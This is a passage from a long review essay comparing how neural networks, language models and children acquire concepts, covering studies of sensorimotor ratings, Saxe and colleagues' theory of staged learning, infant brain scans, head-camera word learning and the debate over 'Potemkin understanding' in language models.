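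Xu, Peng and colleagues link GPT-4's gains to its training on images, because it improved most on the scales most closely related to vision. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, few of which OpenAI disclosed. The jump from 0.26 to 0.91 on ease of imagining also seems too large for images alone to explain. It is easy to tell from text that people can picture a hammer more readily than an idea, so GPT-3.5 may have handled that scale badly for other reasons. Studdiford and colleagues found that image training didn't help with similarity choices, which is another reason for doubt, although they studied a different task.

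Later work finds a smaller gap between models and people. *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models* tested four models on 385 words and found moderately strong agreement with human ratings on the Lancaster scales, though it was weaker on average than for other properties of words. The more advanced models came closer to people. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites evidence that models do much better after further training on some of the human ratings. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) examines such training on the Lancaster norms, which cover nearly 40,000 English words, and tests models on Dutch words and on questions about perception. If training on a few thousand ratings is enough to improve the rest of a model's ratings, the original model may already have contained much of the information without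 using it in its answers.

Some mismatches between language models and people arise more from the question than from the model. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* reports that GPT-4 agreed well with people about the colors of a lion or a peach but not of a bird or shoes. Birds and shoes come in many colors, and people's own ratings were much less consistent for such concepts.

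It may seem surprising that models trained on text do this well. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics*, call this the "distributional paradox". They argue that people have shaped language over many generations to suit human minds, so patterns of word use carry traces of how people perceive and act. They reproduce an analysis of speech to children in which "playdough" appears in a cluster of foods. Small children often eat playdough, although it isn't food. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, likewise note that people can acquire concepts through the senses and movement or from language alone.

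Language models match people better on pleasantness than on touch or movement. Their strengths seem to be the opposite of children's in Sloutsky's account, where children start from appearances. But these results come from finished models, so they don't show what the models learned first. The pattern also disappears if we compare words instead of scales. Across all 18 scales, GPT-4's median correlation with people was 0.65 for concrete words and 0.56 for abstract ones, so abstract words, which children find harder to learn, were also harder for GPT-4.

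## Whether networks acquire categories as infants and children do

A network that sorts objects like an adult may have learned to do so in a way that no child could. To compare the learning itself, researchers examine what a network has learned partway through training, or train it on the kind of material a child gets.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Psychologists have studied one small network in this way since the 1990s. David Rumelhart designed it to learn facts about eight plants and animals, including a pine, a rose, a canary and a salmon. Its input is an item and a relation, such as *canary* and *can*, and it must produce every correct completion, in this case *grow*, *move*, *fly* and *sing*. Each item has its own input unit, so nothing in the input makes a canary more like a robin than like a rose. Any similarity between the network's representations of two items has to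 come from the facts it learns.

*Précis of Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2007) describes how a network represented eight items at several points in its training. After 50 passes through the training facts, it still represented all eight in much the same way. After 100, it had separated the plants from the animals, but it still represented the oak as more similar to the rose than to the pine. After 150, it had also separated the trees from the flowers and the birds from the fish.

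The network learns the broad distinction first because shared properties reinforce one another. Early on, it represents all the animals almost identically, so whatever it learns about one spreads to the rest. Learning that the canary can move also helps with the salmon. Learning that the canary can sing makes the network predict that the salmon can sing too, and the next training on the salmon reverses that change. The effect then grows, because once the network begins to get *can move* right, errors about movement strongly influence how it represents each item, while errors about singing still have very little influence.

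Infants also seem to learn broad categories before narrower ones. In studies by Jean Mandler, Sabina Pauen and others that controlled for how similar the objects looked, infants of seven to nine months distinguished animals from furniture, but they didn't distinguish fish from birds or chairs from tables until later. However, much younger infants can tell cats from horses, and children usually say "dog" before "animal". Rogers and McClelland reply that the younger infants may just pick up similarities among the pictures during the experiment. They add that children start naming things only after learning to tell dogs from other animals. In their simulations, the network can learn names in the same order as children even though its representations separate the broad categories first.

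This is a reasonable reply, but it limits what the network can explain. The network's input contains no information about how anything looks, so it can't be a model of how infants learn to recognize cats. The network also receives the full list of correct answers for each item. Rogers and McClelland treat these answers as events that a child could predict and then observe. A child who watches a cat creep up on a robin will see the robin fly away, without being told that robins fly. But she won't see everything on the list, and she will see some things more often than others.

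### Why the learning comes in stages

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explain the stages with a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has two layers of weights and leaves out the bend that networks normally apply to their sums. Its learning then splits into separate distinctions, such as animal against plant. Each distinction has a strength *s*, which is greater when more of the variation in the facts lies along it. If the network starts with almost no knowledge of a distinction, represented by a small number ε, the time it takes to get within ε of fully learning it is

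t = (τ / s) ln(s / ε),

where τ depends on the learning rate. Strong distinctions therefore come first.

Their example has a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose that all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary. On a convenient scale, the distinction between animals and plants has a strength of 1.73, and the one between the canary and the salmon a strength of 1. With ε at 0.01, the network takes 3.0 units of time to separate the animals from the plants and 4.6 to separate the canary from the salmon. Each separation is fairly sudden, because the learning curve stays nearly flat for a while and then rises steeply.

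The stages come from having more than one layer of weights. A single-layer network could produce exactly the same answers, but its learning time is τ ln(s / ε). It would take 5.2 units to separate animals from plants and 4.6 to separate the canary from the salmon, so it learns everything at about the same time.

The example also reproduces a kind of mistake that children make. Some children believe that worms have bones, which they can't have learned from experience. Similarly, the two-layer network predicts for a time that the salmon flies. If its stages didn't overlap, this prediction would rise from 0 to 0.25 when the network learned what all four items have in common, rise to 0.5 when it separated animals from plants, and fall back to 0 when it separated the canary from the salmon. A prediction of 0.5 is sensible for a learner that has seen only two animals, one of which flies. Saxe and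 colleagues prove that the one-layer network never makes this kind of mistake.

They also work out when a network can learn a category at all. Imagine a category of *K*ₒ items with *K*f characteristic features, in a world of *N*ₒ items and *N*f features. Members have each characteristic feature with probability *p*, and otherwise any item has any feature with a lower probability *q*. The coherence of the category is

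C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] · KₒKf / √(NₒNf),

and the network doesn't pick out the category unless *C* is greater than 1.

This is relevant to Sloutsky's account, which doesn't specify how strong a shared signal has to be before a learner can find it by compression. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and a *q* of 0.1, the network finds a category of 40 items that has 40 characteristic features, even though only 40% of the items possess each one (*C* is 1.26). It fails to find a category of the same size with a single characteristic feature that every item possesses (*C* is 0.28). Many weak signals are more useful to the network than one perfect signal, much as four-year-olds found dense categories easier than sparse ones. The mathematics assumes large numbers, so applying it to a single feature is questionable, and nobody has checked whether children's threshold is close to the network's.

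In the theory, the order in which a network learns categories depends on the structure of the facts. Saxe and colleagues show that if middle-level categories such as *bird* and *fish* differ sharply enough from one another, the network learns them before broader ones. Infants and a network may therefore learn in the same order only because both learn about a world in which animals differ from plants in more ways than birds differ from fish. Karoui, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) report in *An Introduction to Connectionist Theories of Semantic Cognition* that the progression from broad to fine categories persists in today's language models, which learn from text. Because the order appears in such different systems, it is weak evidence that any of them learns as a child does.

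### Visual categories at two months

Infants who look equally long at two pictures may still represent them differently. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) therefore scanned the brains of awake infants, holding their attention with pictures that grew larger on the screen. The results come from 101 infants of about two months, 44 of about nine months and 17 adults. Everyone saw three pictures from each of 12 categories, including cats, birds, trees, towels and shopping carts.

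The researchers used similarity analysis to test whether the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, responded more similarly to two animate things than to an animate and an inanimate one. After they controlled for the color, size, elongation and compactness of the pictured objects, the correlation with the animate–inanimate division was 0.198 at two months, 0.552 at nine months and 0.657 in adults. For the division between large and small objects in real life, it was 0.089, 0.299 and 0.263. Earlier studies of infants' looking had found no sensitivity to these divisions before about ten months.

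The adult figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the final pictures partly for producing the strongest and most distinct responses in these same adults. This doesn't affect the large increase between two and nine months.

O'Doherty and colleagues also compared the scans with AlexNet, an early image network, before and after training. The trained version matched the brain responses better at all three ages, and a version trained without labels gave similar results for infants. So the infants' visual cortex responds to features like those a network can learn from pictures alone. But evolution, rather than learning, could have prepared the visual cortex to respond to them. The researchers leave the question open, but they doubt that experience is the whole explanation, because two-month-olds have seen little and their vision is still poor.

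These findings count against the idea that infants' brains first represent simple visual features and only later build categories from them. The ventral cortex already had category structure, but a region on the side of the brain that processes images at an earlier stage, and that responds to objects in adults, showed none in either infant group. The findings also don't clearly support the idea that infants learn broad categories before fine ones, because at two months the signal for individual categories such as *cat* was about as strong as the signal for animacy.

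The scans are consistent with Sloutsky's account, in which perceptual groupings like these later become concepts. They suggest that this process begins earlier than looking studies could show, but they do not show whether infants form the first groupings by compression or are born with some of them.

The infants' visual categories are not yet concepts they can name and reason with. Removing four simple features still leaves similarities in appearance, because cats, birds and squirrels also share eyes, legs and rounded bodies. The rubber duck falls among the animals in the researchers' maps of the brain responses at all three ages, where they label it animate and the trees, which are alive, inanimate. The responses apparently reflect whether something looks like an animal more than whether it is alive. Adults have the same visual grouping, but they also know that the duck is a toy.

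The experiment did not test whether infants expect a cat to move by itself or to have anything inside it. In The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age*, O'Doherty accepts that the infants can distinguish a cat but asks, "do they know what that is, what it means?"

### Shape, size and pattern

Children who learn a new noun tend to extend it to things of the same shape, rather than the same size, color or texture. Psychologists call this tendency the shape bias. Image networks trained on ImageNet often rely on texture instead.

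In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) gave 24 children aged five to seven and a small image network the same invented categories to learn. A category such as *modi* depended on shape, size or surface pattern. The children saw six pairs of objects for six seconds each. For one, three or all six of the pairs, the experimenter said either that both objects were modis or that only one was. For the others, she just said, "Look at these!" The pairs were either closely matched, which made the relevant feature easy to isolate, or loosely matched, which obscured it. The children then had to find the six modis among 12 new objects. The table shows the average scores.

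| Defining feature | Pairs | Children, 1 label | Network, 1 label | Children, 6 labels | Network, 6 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Closely matched | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Shape | Loosely matched | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Pattern | Closely matched | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Pattern | Loosely matched | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Size | Closely matched | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
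| Size | Loosely matched | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

The children did better than the network on shape but worse on size. With one label and closely matched pairs, the children scored 1.00 on shape and the network scored 0.53, while on size the children scored 0.69 and the network scored 0.91. More labels made no reliable difference to the children overall, but they helped the network with pattern and, when the pairs were closely matched, with shape.

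The network had two advantages over the children in this comparison. For the pairs without labels, the network received information about whether the two objects belonged to the same category, but the children did not. It also went through its training 200 times. Given these advantages, its poor results on shape are more striking and its success with few labels is less impressive.

The scores also seem to measure different things. As Qiu and Leong describe it, a child's score is the share of the six modis that she identified, so a child who called all 12 objects modis would score 1.00. The network's score also counts the objects that weren't modis. Each of the 24 children learned six categories, so each of the children's averages in the table is based on only about eight results. The general contrast between shape and size is more reliable than any single number.

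The biggest difference between the children and the network is probably experience. The children had spent years learning nouns, many of which name things of a particular shape, and "a modi" sounds like another such noun. They might have done better on size if the experimenter had used an adjective. The network apparently began with no training on other images. Qiu and Leong cite work by Reuben Feinman and Brenden Lake in which simple networks developed a shape bias after three or four examples and then learned more efficiently. The lack of a shape bias may therefore be due more to a network's training than to how networks learn in general.

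### Learning from children's head cameras

One way to reduce the difference in experience is to train a network on what a child saw and heard. The recordings come from projects such as the one *SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes, in which infants wore a head-mounted camera for about two hours a week. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of video from one child aged 6 to 25 months, or around 1% of the child's waking life in that period.

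Their network turns a video frame into a vector **v** and the words spoken at that moment into a vector **u**. For each frame, the error is

−log [exp(v · u / T) / Σ exp(v · u′ / T)],

where the sum runs over all the utterances in a batch, including the right one, and *T* is a constant. The error is small when the frame's vector is closer to its own utterance than to the others. Nobody tells the network which word goes with which object. But if people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the word's vector gradually moves toward frames with balls in them. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning and have proposed that children do it too.

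The researchers tested the network by giving it a word and four frames. It chose the right frame 61.6% of the time across 22 categories, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, scored only 66.7%. Some of the test categories, such as *floor* and *hand*, are ambiguous in the video.

Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, trained separate networks on recordings from three children and tested them on 41 categories. The best network for each child scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The parents of the child whose network scored 43% often talked about things that weren't in view, so the lower score may have been due to the conversation rather than the network.

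O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2025) found in *Models trained on infant views are more predictive of infant visual cortex* that a network trained on one child's video matched brain scans of two-month-olds' ventral cortex better than CLIP did, while CLIP was the better match for adults. This is suggestive, but the networks' training data differed in amount as well as in point of view. The child was also at least six months old when the recordings began, so the video isn't a record of a two-month-old's experience.

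The largest study of this kind gives a more mixed picture. In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. Their best network chose the right photograph for a word, again from four options, 81.6% of the time. But the network's visual part had already been trained on about 1.7 billion internet images. A child who is awake for 4,000 hours a year and sees a new picture every second would need 118 years to see that many. When the researchers replaced the visual part with one trained only on the children's video, the scores were far lower, though still well above chance.

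The weaker visual networks could sort the test photographs by category almost perfectly, but they had difficulty connecting words to objects in cluttered scenes from children's homes. Another difficulty was that few utterances described what the child could see. The researchers estimated that only about 16% referred to something visible in the matching frame. The best network did better (88.8%) when it was trained only on a selection of such utterances. Children may make a similar selection by following a speaker's gaze, but here another AI system made it for the network.

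The learning curves differ too. The networks began to link words to objects with very little video and improved steadily with more. One-year-olds understand few of the tested words, even though they have been awake for more hours than the whole video collection contains. They then learn very quickly during their second year. Frank and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including better memory and attention, better visual representations and a growing ability to work out what others mean. Some of the sudden growth may also come from children getting better at showing what they know. The networks' curves aren't really developmental curves, since each point comes from a separate network trained on a different amount of data. Even so, a learner that only links words with what is in view doesn't produce the acceleration seen in children.

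Unlike these networks, children also can't go through their experiences repeatedly in random order. Frank and colleagues' networks went through the shuffled video 20 times. Training on events in sequence is harder because new learning tends to disrupt earlier learning, which Karoui and colleagues call catastrophic interference. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, trained a network on the SAYCam video in a single chronological pass, but let it reuse some stored examples. It came much closer to the results of shuffled training than earlier methods of learning from a continuous stream. Shuffling is therefore less essential than it seemed, although the network still needed a memory of past examples.

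### Geometry and number

Wang and Varma (2026), in *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts*, looked for a developmental order in an ordinary image classifier, ResNet-50. They tested it after each of its 90 passes through ImageNet. The geometry test covered 43 concepts in seven classes. Five of six images shared a property, such as having a right angle, and the network's choice was the image whose vector was least like the others. The human results came from 400 people aged 6 to 51.

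People improved with age in all seven classes. The network improved in four, which included straight lines, closed shapes, circles and distances, but hardly improved on symmetrical figures, mirror images or transformations such as rotation. Its overall accuracy over training correlated with people's accuracy over age at 0.50, with two training passes counted as one year. This isn't strong evidence that the network and people develop in the same way, because any two curves that rise and then level off tend to correlate.

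Wang and Varma suggest that people may be born with the three kinds of concept that the network didn't learn, or may learn them at school. For transformations, the first explanation doesn't fit well with a study they cite by Véronique Izard and Elizabeth Spelke, in which children aged three to six were sensitive to all eight concepts about lines, angles and points but to none of the eight transformations. The network thus failed at something children also find hard, which is the closest Wang and Varma come to finding that the network and children learn concepts in the same order.

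The network's failure with mirror images may have a simpler cause. During training, the program flipped half of the photographs left to right without changing their labels, which teaches a network to ignore the difference between an object and its mirror image.

The results for number are clearer. People are quicker to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are far apart, and when they are small. Wang and Varma gave the network pictures of one to nine items and assumed that less similar vectors would mean a quicker decision. Over training, the vectors came to predict both patterns, though the small-number effect was weaker. When the researchers used the vectors to place the numbers along a line, the numbers came closer to their correct order as training went on. The distance effect was weakest for the most varied pictures, such as clip art, and the small-number effect was weakest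 for the simplest, which showed only black circles.

Nobody had trained the network to count or compare, so at least some of the structure that Carey attributes to an innate number system can arise from learning to classify photographs. But the network never used this structure to decide anything, whereas the infants in Carey's example crawled toward the bucket with more crackers.

### Bodies and goals

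If a network succeeds without something that children have, that thing can't be necessary for the success. The network trained on one child's video had no body, and no one corrected its guesses, yet it learned to link words with objects. Failures are harder to interpret because networks differ from children in many ways, any of which could be responsible.

Even the successes may depend on the actions of the child wearing the camera. The child turned toward toys, picked them up and held them close, which helped the network even though it has no body of its own. A fairer test of whether bodies matter would compare this video with recordings from a camera in the corner of the same room. Brain development may also depend on the body. Rhodri Cusack, who led the infant scanning project, told The Transmitter that the region on the side of the brain may develop slowly because it depends on infants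 learning to reach for and grab things.

Networks also have different goals from children, if they have goals at all. All mistakes count equally in an image classifier's training, whereas a toddler has reasons to care whether something is food, whether it might bite and what her mother is looking at. Wang and Varma acknowledge that people use vision for much more than naming objects, including following things as they move and imagining them from another angle. They suggest training networks on a wider range of tasks.

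Researchers could also add the missing abilities one at a time. For example, they could take a network trained on children's video and add information about where the speaker is looking. If its word learning then started slowly and sped up, as children's does, that would be better evidence than a high final score that the network learns the way children do.

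## Whether likeness shows that an AI system understands a concept

Networks and people often agree about which things are alike, though not always for the same reasons. Whether this agreement amounts to understanding depends on what understanding is. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up past observations in a table and gets 83% of a test right. The other calculates the distance as ½gt², where *g* is acceleration due to gravity and *t* is time, but gets only 76% right because the formula ignores air resistance.

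Someone who equates understanding with good performance will say the table understands more, but someone who thinks understanding depends on what a system has inside will prefer the formula, which represents how distance depends on time. If the table covers only whole seconds, it has no answer for 1.5 seconds, while the formula gives 11 meters. People who hold either view can add a condition about where the system's model or ability came from, or about whether the system has conscious experience. People who argue about whether AI systems have concepts usually rely on one of these ideas, often without stating it.

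### The argument from likeness

1. To grasp a concept is to have a representation with a certain structure.
2. The network has a representation with that structure.
3. So the network grasps the concept.

*Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, 2024) makes the best case for treating concepts as structured representations. It argues that vectors can do everything psychologists have said concepts must do. Distances between vectors can represent typicality, so *robin* is closer to *bird* than *penguin* is. Differences between vectors can represent relations, so subtracting *car* from *cars* and adding the result to *apple* gives a vector close to *apples*.

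Vectors can also store separate facts about one thing, such as Keil's animal with a raccoon's looks and skunk parents. In a made-up example, the vectors are *parents* (1, 1, −1, −1), *looks* (1, −1, 1, −1), *skunk* (1, −1, 1, 1) and *raccoon* (1, 1, 1, −1). We multiply *parents* by *skunk* entry by entry, do the same with *looks* and *raccoon*, and add the two results to get the animal's vector, (2, −2, 0, 0). To find its parents' species, we multiply this vector by *parents* entry by entry, then score each species by multiplying its entries by the matching entries of the result and adding the products. *Skunk* scores 4 and *raccoon* scores 0. If we multiply by *looks* instead, *raccoon* scores 4 and *skunk* scores 0. With thousands of random entries per vector, the same method works approximately for many facts at once.

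A vector can therefore represent what an animal's parents were as well as what it looks like. But the numbers (2, −2, 0, 0) carry no information about parents for a system that never multiplies them by *parents*. Piantadosi and colleagues accept this. On their view, a vector gets its meaning from its role in a larger computation, which philosophers call its conceptual role. They compare it to a computer that has no built-in fractions and stores one half as the pair (1, 2) and one third as (1, 3). It adds pairs by the rule

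(a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd),

which gives (5, 6), or five sixths. Nothing in the pair itself makes the 1 the numerator. If the 2 were the numerator, the pairs would stand for 2 and 3, and the rule would give the wrong sum.

The argument from likeness usually starts from similarity scores. The view that concepts are vectors gives little support to this form of the argument, because representational similarity analysis compares distances between representations, and two systems can have the same distances but use them quite differently.

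The view is also compatible with very different kinds of system. Parab (2026), in *Towards a universal language of concepts*, proposes that concepts are programs, but Piantadosi and colleagues think vectors can encode programs too. If vectors can encode any computation, they can also encode a look-up table, so we can't tell which kind of system a network is just from its use of vectors. In the example, *skunk* and *raccoon* also had to be unrelated vectors to keep the answers apart, whereas a good map of similarities would place two small furry mammals close together. Piantadosi and colleagues list this conflict among the questions they haven't solved.

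*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that networks have part of the right structure for understanding concepts. Researchers who examine language models find *features*, internal representations that respond to the same person or property under many different descriptions. Linking such descriptions is one of the main things a concept does for a person. However, the review also concludes that these features exist alongside shallow shortcuts, so a model could have a good representation of skunks and still answer a particular question about them by a shortcut that doesn't use it. The object studies also found only partial matches, such as an "animal" dimension that gave high values to cages.

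The argument from likeness therefore fails if "structure" means a pattern of similarities, because such a pattern isn't enough for a concept. If "structure" also includes how the system uses the representation, the argument is much stronger, but similarity scores then provide only a small part of the necessary evidence.

### One concept or several

The argument also assumes there is one structure to look for. The philosopher Edouard Machery denies this in the précis of his book *Doing without Concepts* (2009). He takes psychologists to mean by a concept of dogs the information about dogs that people store in long-term memory and use by default when they classify, reason or talk about dogs. He argues that a person typically has several such bodies of information, including a prototype, a set of remembered dogs, and a theory about what causes dogs to be as they are. People can use each one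 to classify and to reason, often through a different mental process.

Machery counts two pieces of information as belonging to different concepts if retrieving one doesn't make the other easier to retrieve, or if they lead to conflicting judgments and the person treats neither as overruling the other. For example, someone may believe that grandmothers have gray hair and that they are mothers of parents. If she meets a young-looking grandmother, she lets the second belief overrule the first, so both can be part of one concept. In a study by Machery and Seppälä, however, between 20% and 80% of participants, depending on the sentences, agreed with both claims in pairs such as that tomatoes are in a sense a fruit and that they are in a sense not a fruit. Machery suggests that they used a theory for one answer and a prototype for the other.

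He concludes that psychologists should probably stop using the word *concept*. Samples of water have a lot in common because they are made of the same molecules, which makes *water* a useful scientific category. Prototypes, remembered examples and theories have much less in common, so the search for a general theory of concepts may be a waste of time.

The tomato study is rather weak support for this. The phrase "in a sense" prompts people to look for a second meaning, and *fruit* has one meaning for botanists and another for cooks. People could therefore agree with both sentences while having a single concept of tomatoes. Machery acknowledges that other explanations are possible. Some psychologists accept that separate bodies of information exist but treat them as parts of one concept.

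Developmental psychologists Yermolayeva and Rakison give another reply in *Developing without concepts*, a commentary on Machery's précis. They argue that remembered examples, prototypes and theories emerge one after another within a single system, so the same processes may produce them all. Weiskopf, in *Observational concepts*, describes how this could happen. A child's concept of cats may start as a bare mental symbol that the sight of a cat activates. The symbol lets her attend to cats, so she notices their tails and their purring, and what she learns becomes part of the concept. She may later add memories of particular cats and a prototype.

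A shared history doesn't make the results the same kind of thing. Muscle cells and nerve cells descend from one fertilized egg, but biologists still have good reasons to study them separately. The reply does, however, count against Machery's suggestion that people probably acquire the three by distinct processes. How the three are connected also matters, because if a child's theory of cats grows out of her prototype, a good prototype is a sign that the rest may follow, though nobody has shown that this holds for a network.

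Machery's distinction between prototypes, exemplars and theories is useful even if we keep the word *concept*. The question of whether a model has the concept *bird* may have up to three answers, one for each. A model that gives human-like typicality ratings has something like a prototype, but researchers need other tests to find out whether it has anything like a theory.

### The argument from difference

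1. Human concepts grow out of perception, through attention and words.
2. The network's representations did not develop in this way.
3. So the network has no concepts.

Psychologists disagree about how human concepts begin. *Learning and Using Abstract Words* contrasts Quinn and Eimas's view, that infants gradually enrich their perceptual categories, with Mandler's view that a second process is involved. Carey holds that some concepts are innate. Because the question is unsettled, an argument that depends on Sloutsky's account of development is no more certain than that account.

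The claim about networks is also too general. It fits a language model trained only on text quite well, but fits a network trained on video from a child's head camera much less well, because that network linked spoken words to things in view.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises without a third, that only something with a human-like origin can have concepts. Origin might explain how a person came to have a concept, or it might be part of what makes the concept a concept *of dogs*.

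In Weiskopf's account, a person who learns a concept from perception builds a detector for a certain kind of appearance and a link from that detector to a mental symbol. The detector responds to things that look like cats, while the symbol stands for things that *are* cats, so the person can think that something that looks like a cat is only a puppet. He argues that the link to perception is not part of what makes the symbol a concept.

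He supports this with cases of associative agnosia, in which brain damage leaves people unable to identify objects by sight. One patient, C.K., could describe objects in detail, recognize them by touch and answer questions about how they looked. Another, who played in a military brass band, had trouble identifying objects by sight but could describe the nonvisual properties of brass instruments in detail. Conversely, other patients can identify members of a category after losing nearly all the knowledge they would need to reason about it.

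These patients show that a person can keep a concept after losing its link to sight. They don't show that someone could acquire the concept without that link, because they had seen for years before they became ill. People born blind are a better test, and their grasp of words like *glance* suggests that people can acquire at least part of a visual concept without vision. But unlike a text-only model, blind people have other senses and live among other people.

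A person can go from the word "Paris" to the city by visiting it, but *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a language model only ever goes from words to other words. Even if the words play the same roles in the model as in a person, the person's concepts rest on experience and shared practices, so the patterns a model learns are "shadows of meaningful human language use, not meaning itself."

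This is a serious argument, but people also rely on one another's words. Someone who has never been to Paris can think about the city because the people she learned the word from had contact with it. A model's training text comes from such people too. A defender of the argument could reply that she already has concepts acquired through experience, which help her make sense of what she hears. That is true, but it shows only that *some* contact with the world matters. Many current systems also process images and act through software, so the argument applies less clearly to them.

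A representation's origin sometimes determines what it is about. Suppose one person remembers the face of one identical twin, and another person remembers the face of the other. The memories may match in every detail, but each is a memory of the twin that person met. Similarly, the history of a network's "dog" vector may help determine whether it is about dogs or only about photographs and descriptions of dogs. But the twin example doesn't show that a representation with an unusual history is about nothing.

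Another version of the argument concerns causes. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer characterize understanding as causal knowledge about concepts, and adds that a system that learns only correlations may be unable to acquire it. This is a reason to doubt that language models understand concepts, but researchers can test for such knowledge. A model that correctly predicts what happens when someone changes one part of a new situation has evidently acquired some causal knowledge, whatever its training objective.

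The argument from difference supports a narrower conclusion than its stated one. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of understanding. A system has functional understanding if it can put information to good use in many different tasks, while human-like understanding also involves a body and experience. The paper denies that language models have human-like understanding, and facts about a model's origin are good evidence that it doesn't. These facts also help to predict where a model will do badly, such as on how things feel to the touch, but they don't settle whether it has functional understanding.

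### The argument from use

1. Whoever can apply a concept, explain it and reason with it grasps it.
2. The model can do these things.
3. So the model grasps the concept.

We usually judge whether people understand a concept from a small sample of what they can do. A teacher who hears a student define a haiku well assumes that the student can also recognize one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this inference is unsafe with language models.

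Exams work on people, they say, because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of orderly ways. Someone who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way each time, and one question can reveal the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation *f* as a rule that gives each possible example or definition a 1 if it is correct and a 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions *S* such that

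if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who passes the keystone must therefore have understood the concept. The proof doesn't cover a model whose misunderstandings lie outside *F*ₕ, which can answer every keystone question correctly and still get other questions about the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call these errors *potemkins*, after the fake villages supposedly built to hide the lack of real ones.

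The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, including analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked them to classify examples, produce new ones under certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, but when asked to complete one, it supplied "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". It then correctly said that the two words don't rhyme.

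Two more tests, given to nine models, checked whether each model's answers were consistent. In one, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to identify which it was. In the other, a model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. It also graded answers it had deliberately made slightly wrong.

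Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate wherever a model could be right half the time by guessing, so a score of 1 means the model did no better than chance. The table gives their average scores and the error rates before any doubling.

| Test | Published score | Plain error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | 27% |
| Producing an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing an example | 0.40 | 40% |
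| Recognizing its own examples | 0.22 | 11% |
| Grading its own answers | 0.62 | 31% |

Another version of the paper gives 0.44 for classification, but its figures for the separate models average 0.55. Mancoridis and colleagues call the last score a lower bound, because a model that makes a mistake and then approves it doesn't count as failing. The bound on the plain scale is 31%, and each of those cases could involve a wrong answer or a wrong grade, so the score doesn't mean that at least 62% of answers were mistaken.

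### How strong the Potemkin evidence is

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes two main criticisms. The first is that a good definition doesn't prove that a person understands a concept, because students memorize definitions they can't apply. The second is that the study has no human comparison group, so nobody knows how many of these questions people would get wrong. The post also objects to the doubled scores, but when it converts them back, it also halves the scores for producing and editing examples, which Mancoridis and colleagues had never doubled. This makes the models look better than they were.

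The criticism about people is right, and developmental research supports it. Four- and five-year-olds learned to sort Ziblets by a rule, then ignored the rule when they guessed at hidden properties. C.K. could describe objects that he couldn't identify by sight. Neither case is a simple misunderstanding like the one about eight syllables. People can evidently use a concept in some ways but not others, and we don't usually conclude that they lack the concept.

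Mancoridis and colleagues reply that their tasks aren't too hard, and give examples of errors that no one who understood the concept would make. The rhyme for "out" is convincing. But under their strict formal definition, a model that defines a concept correctly and then gives a single wrong answer has potemkin understanding. People make slips too, so it would be more useful to compare how often models fail with how often people who give equally good definitions do. The classification of psychological biases also relies on experts' labels for 40 posts from an online forum where people ask if they are overreacting, and experts could reasonably disagree about some of the labels.

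Across the nine models, the published scores on the two tests of self-agreement have a correlation of about −0.5, whereas the correlation should be positive if both tests measured the same incoherence. GPT-4o was the worst at recognizing its own examples but among the better models at grading its own answers, and o3-mini was the reverse. Nine models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the results don't support the idea of a single underlying fault.

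The most persuasive result for the Potemkin view is a smaller one. Mancoridis and colleagues made the keystone harder by requiring a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept. Models that passed did only modestly better on ten further examples, so for these models a few correct uses were also a poor guide to the rest.

All the models in the study came out in 2024 or early 2025. *Frontier Lag* (2026) finds that the typical academic evaluation tests a model almost a generation behind the best available at the time. The error rates are therefore weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The warning about exams still applies to any system whose mistakes may differ from ours, because it doesn't depend on those rates.

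### Knowing and applying

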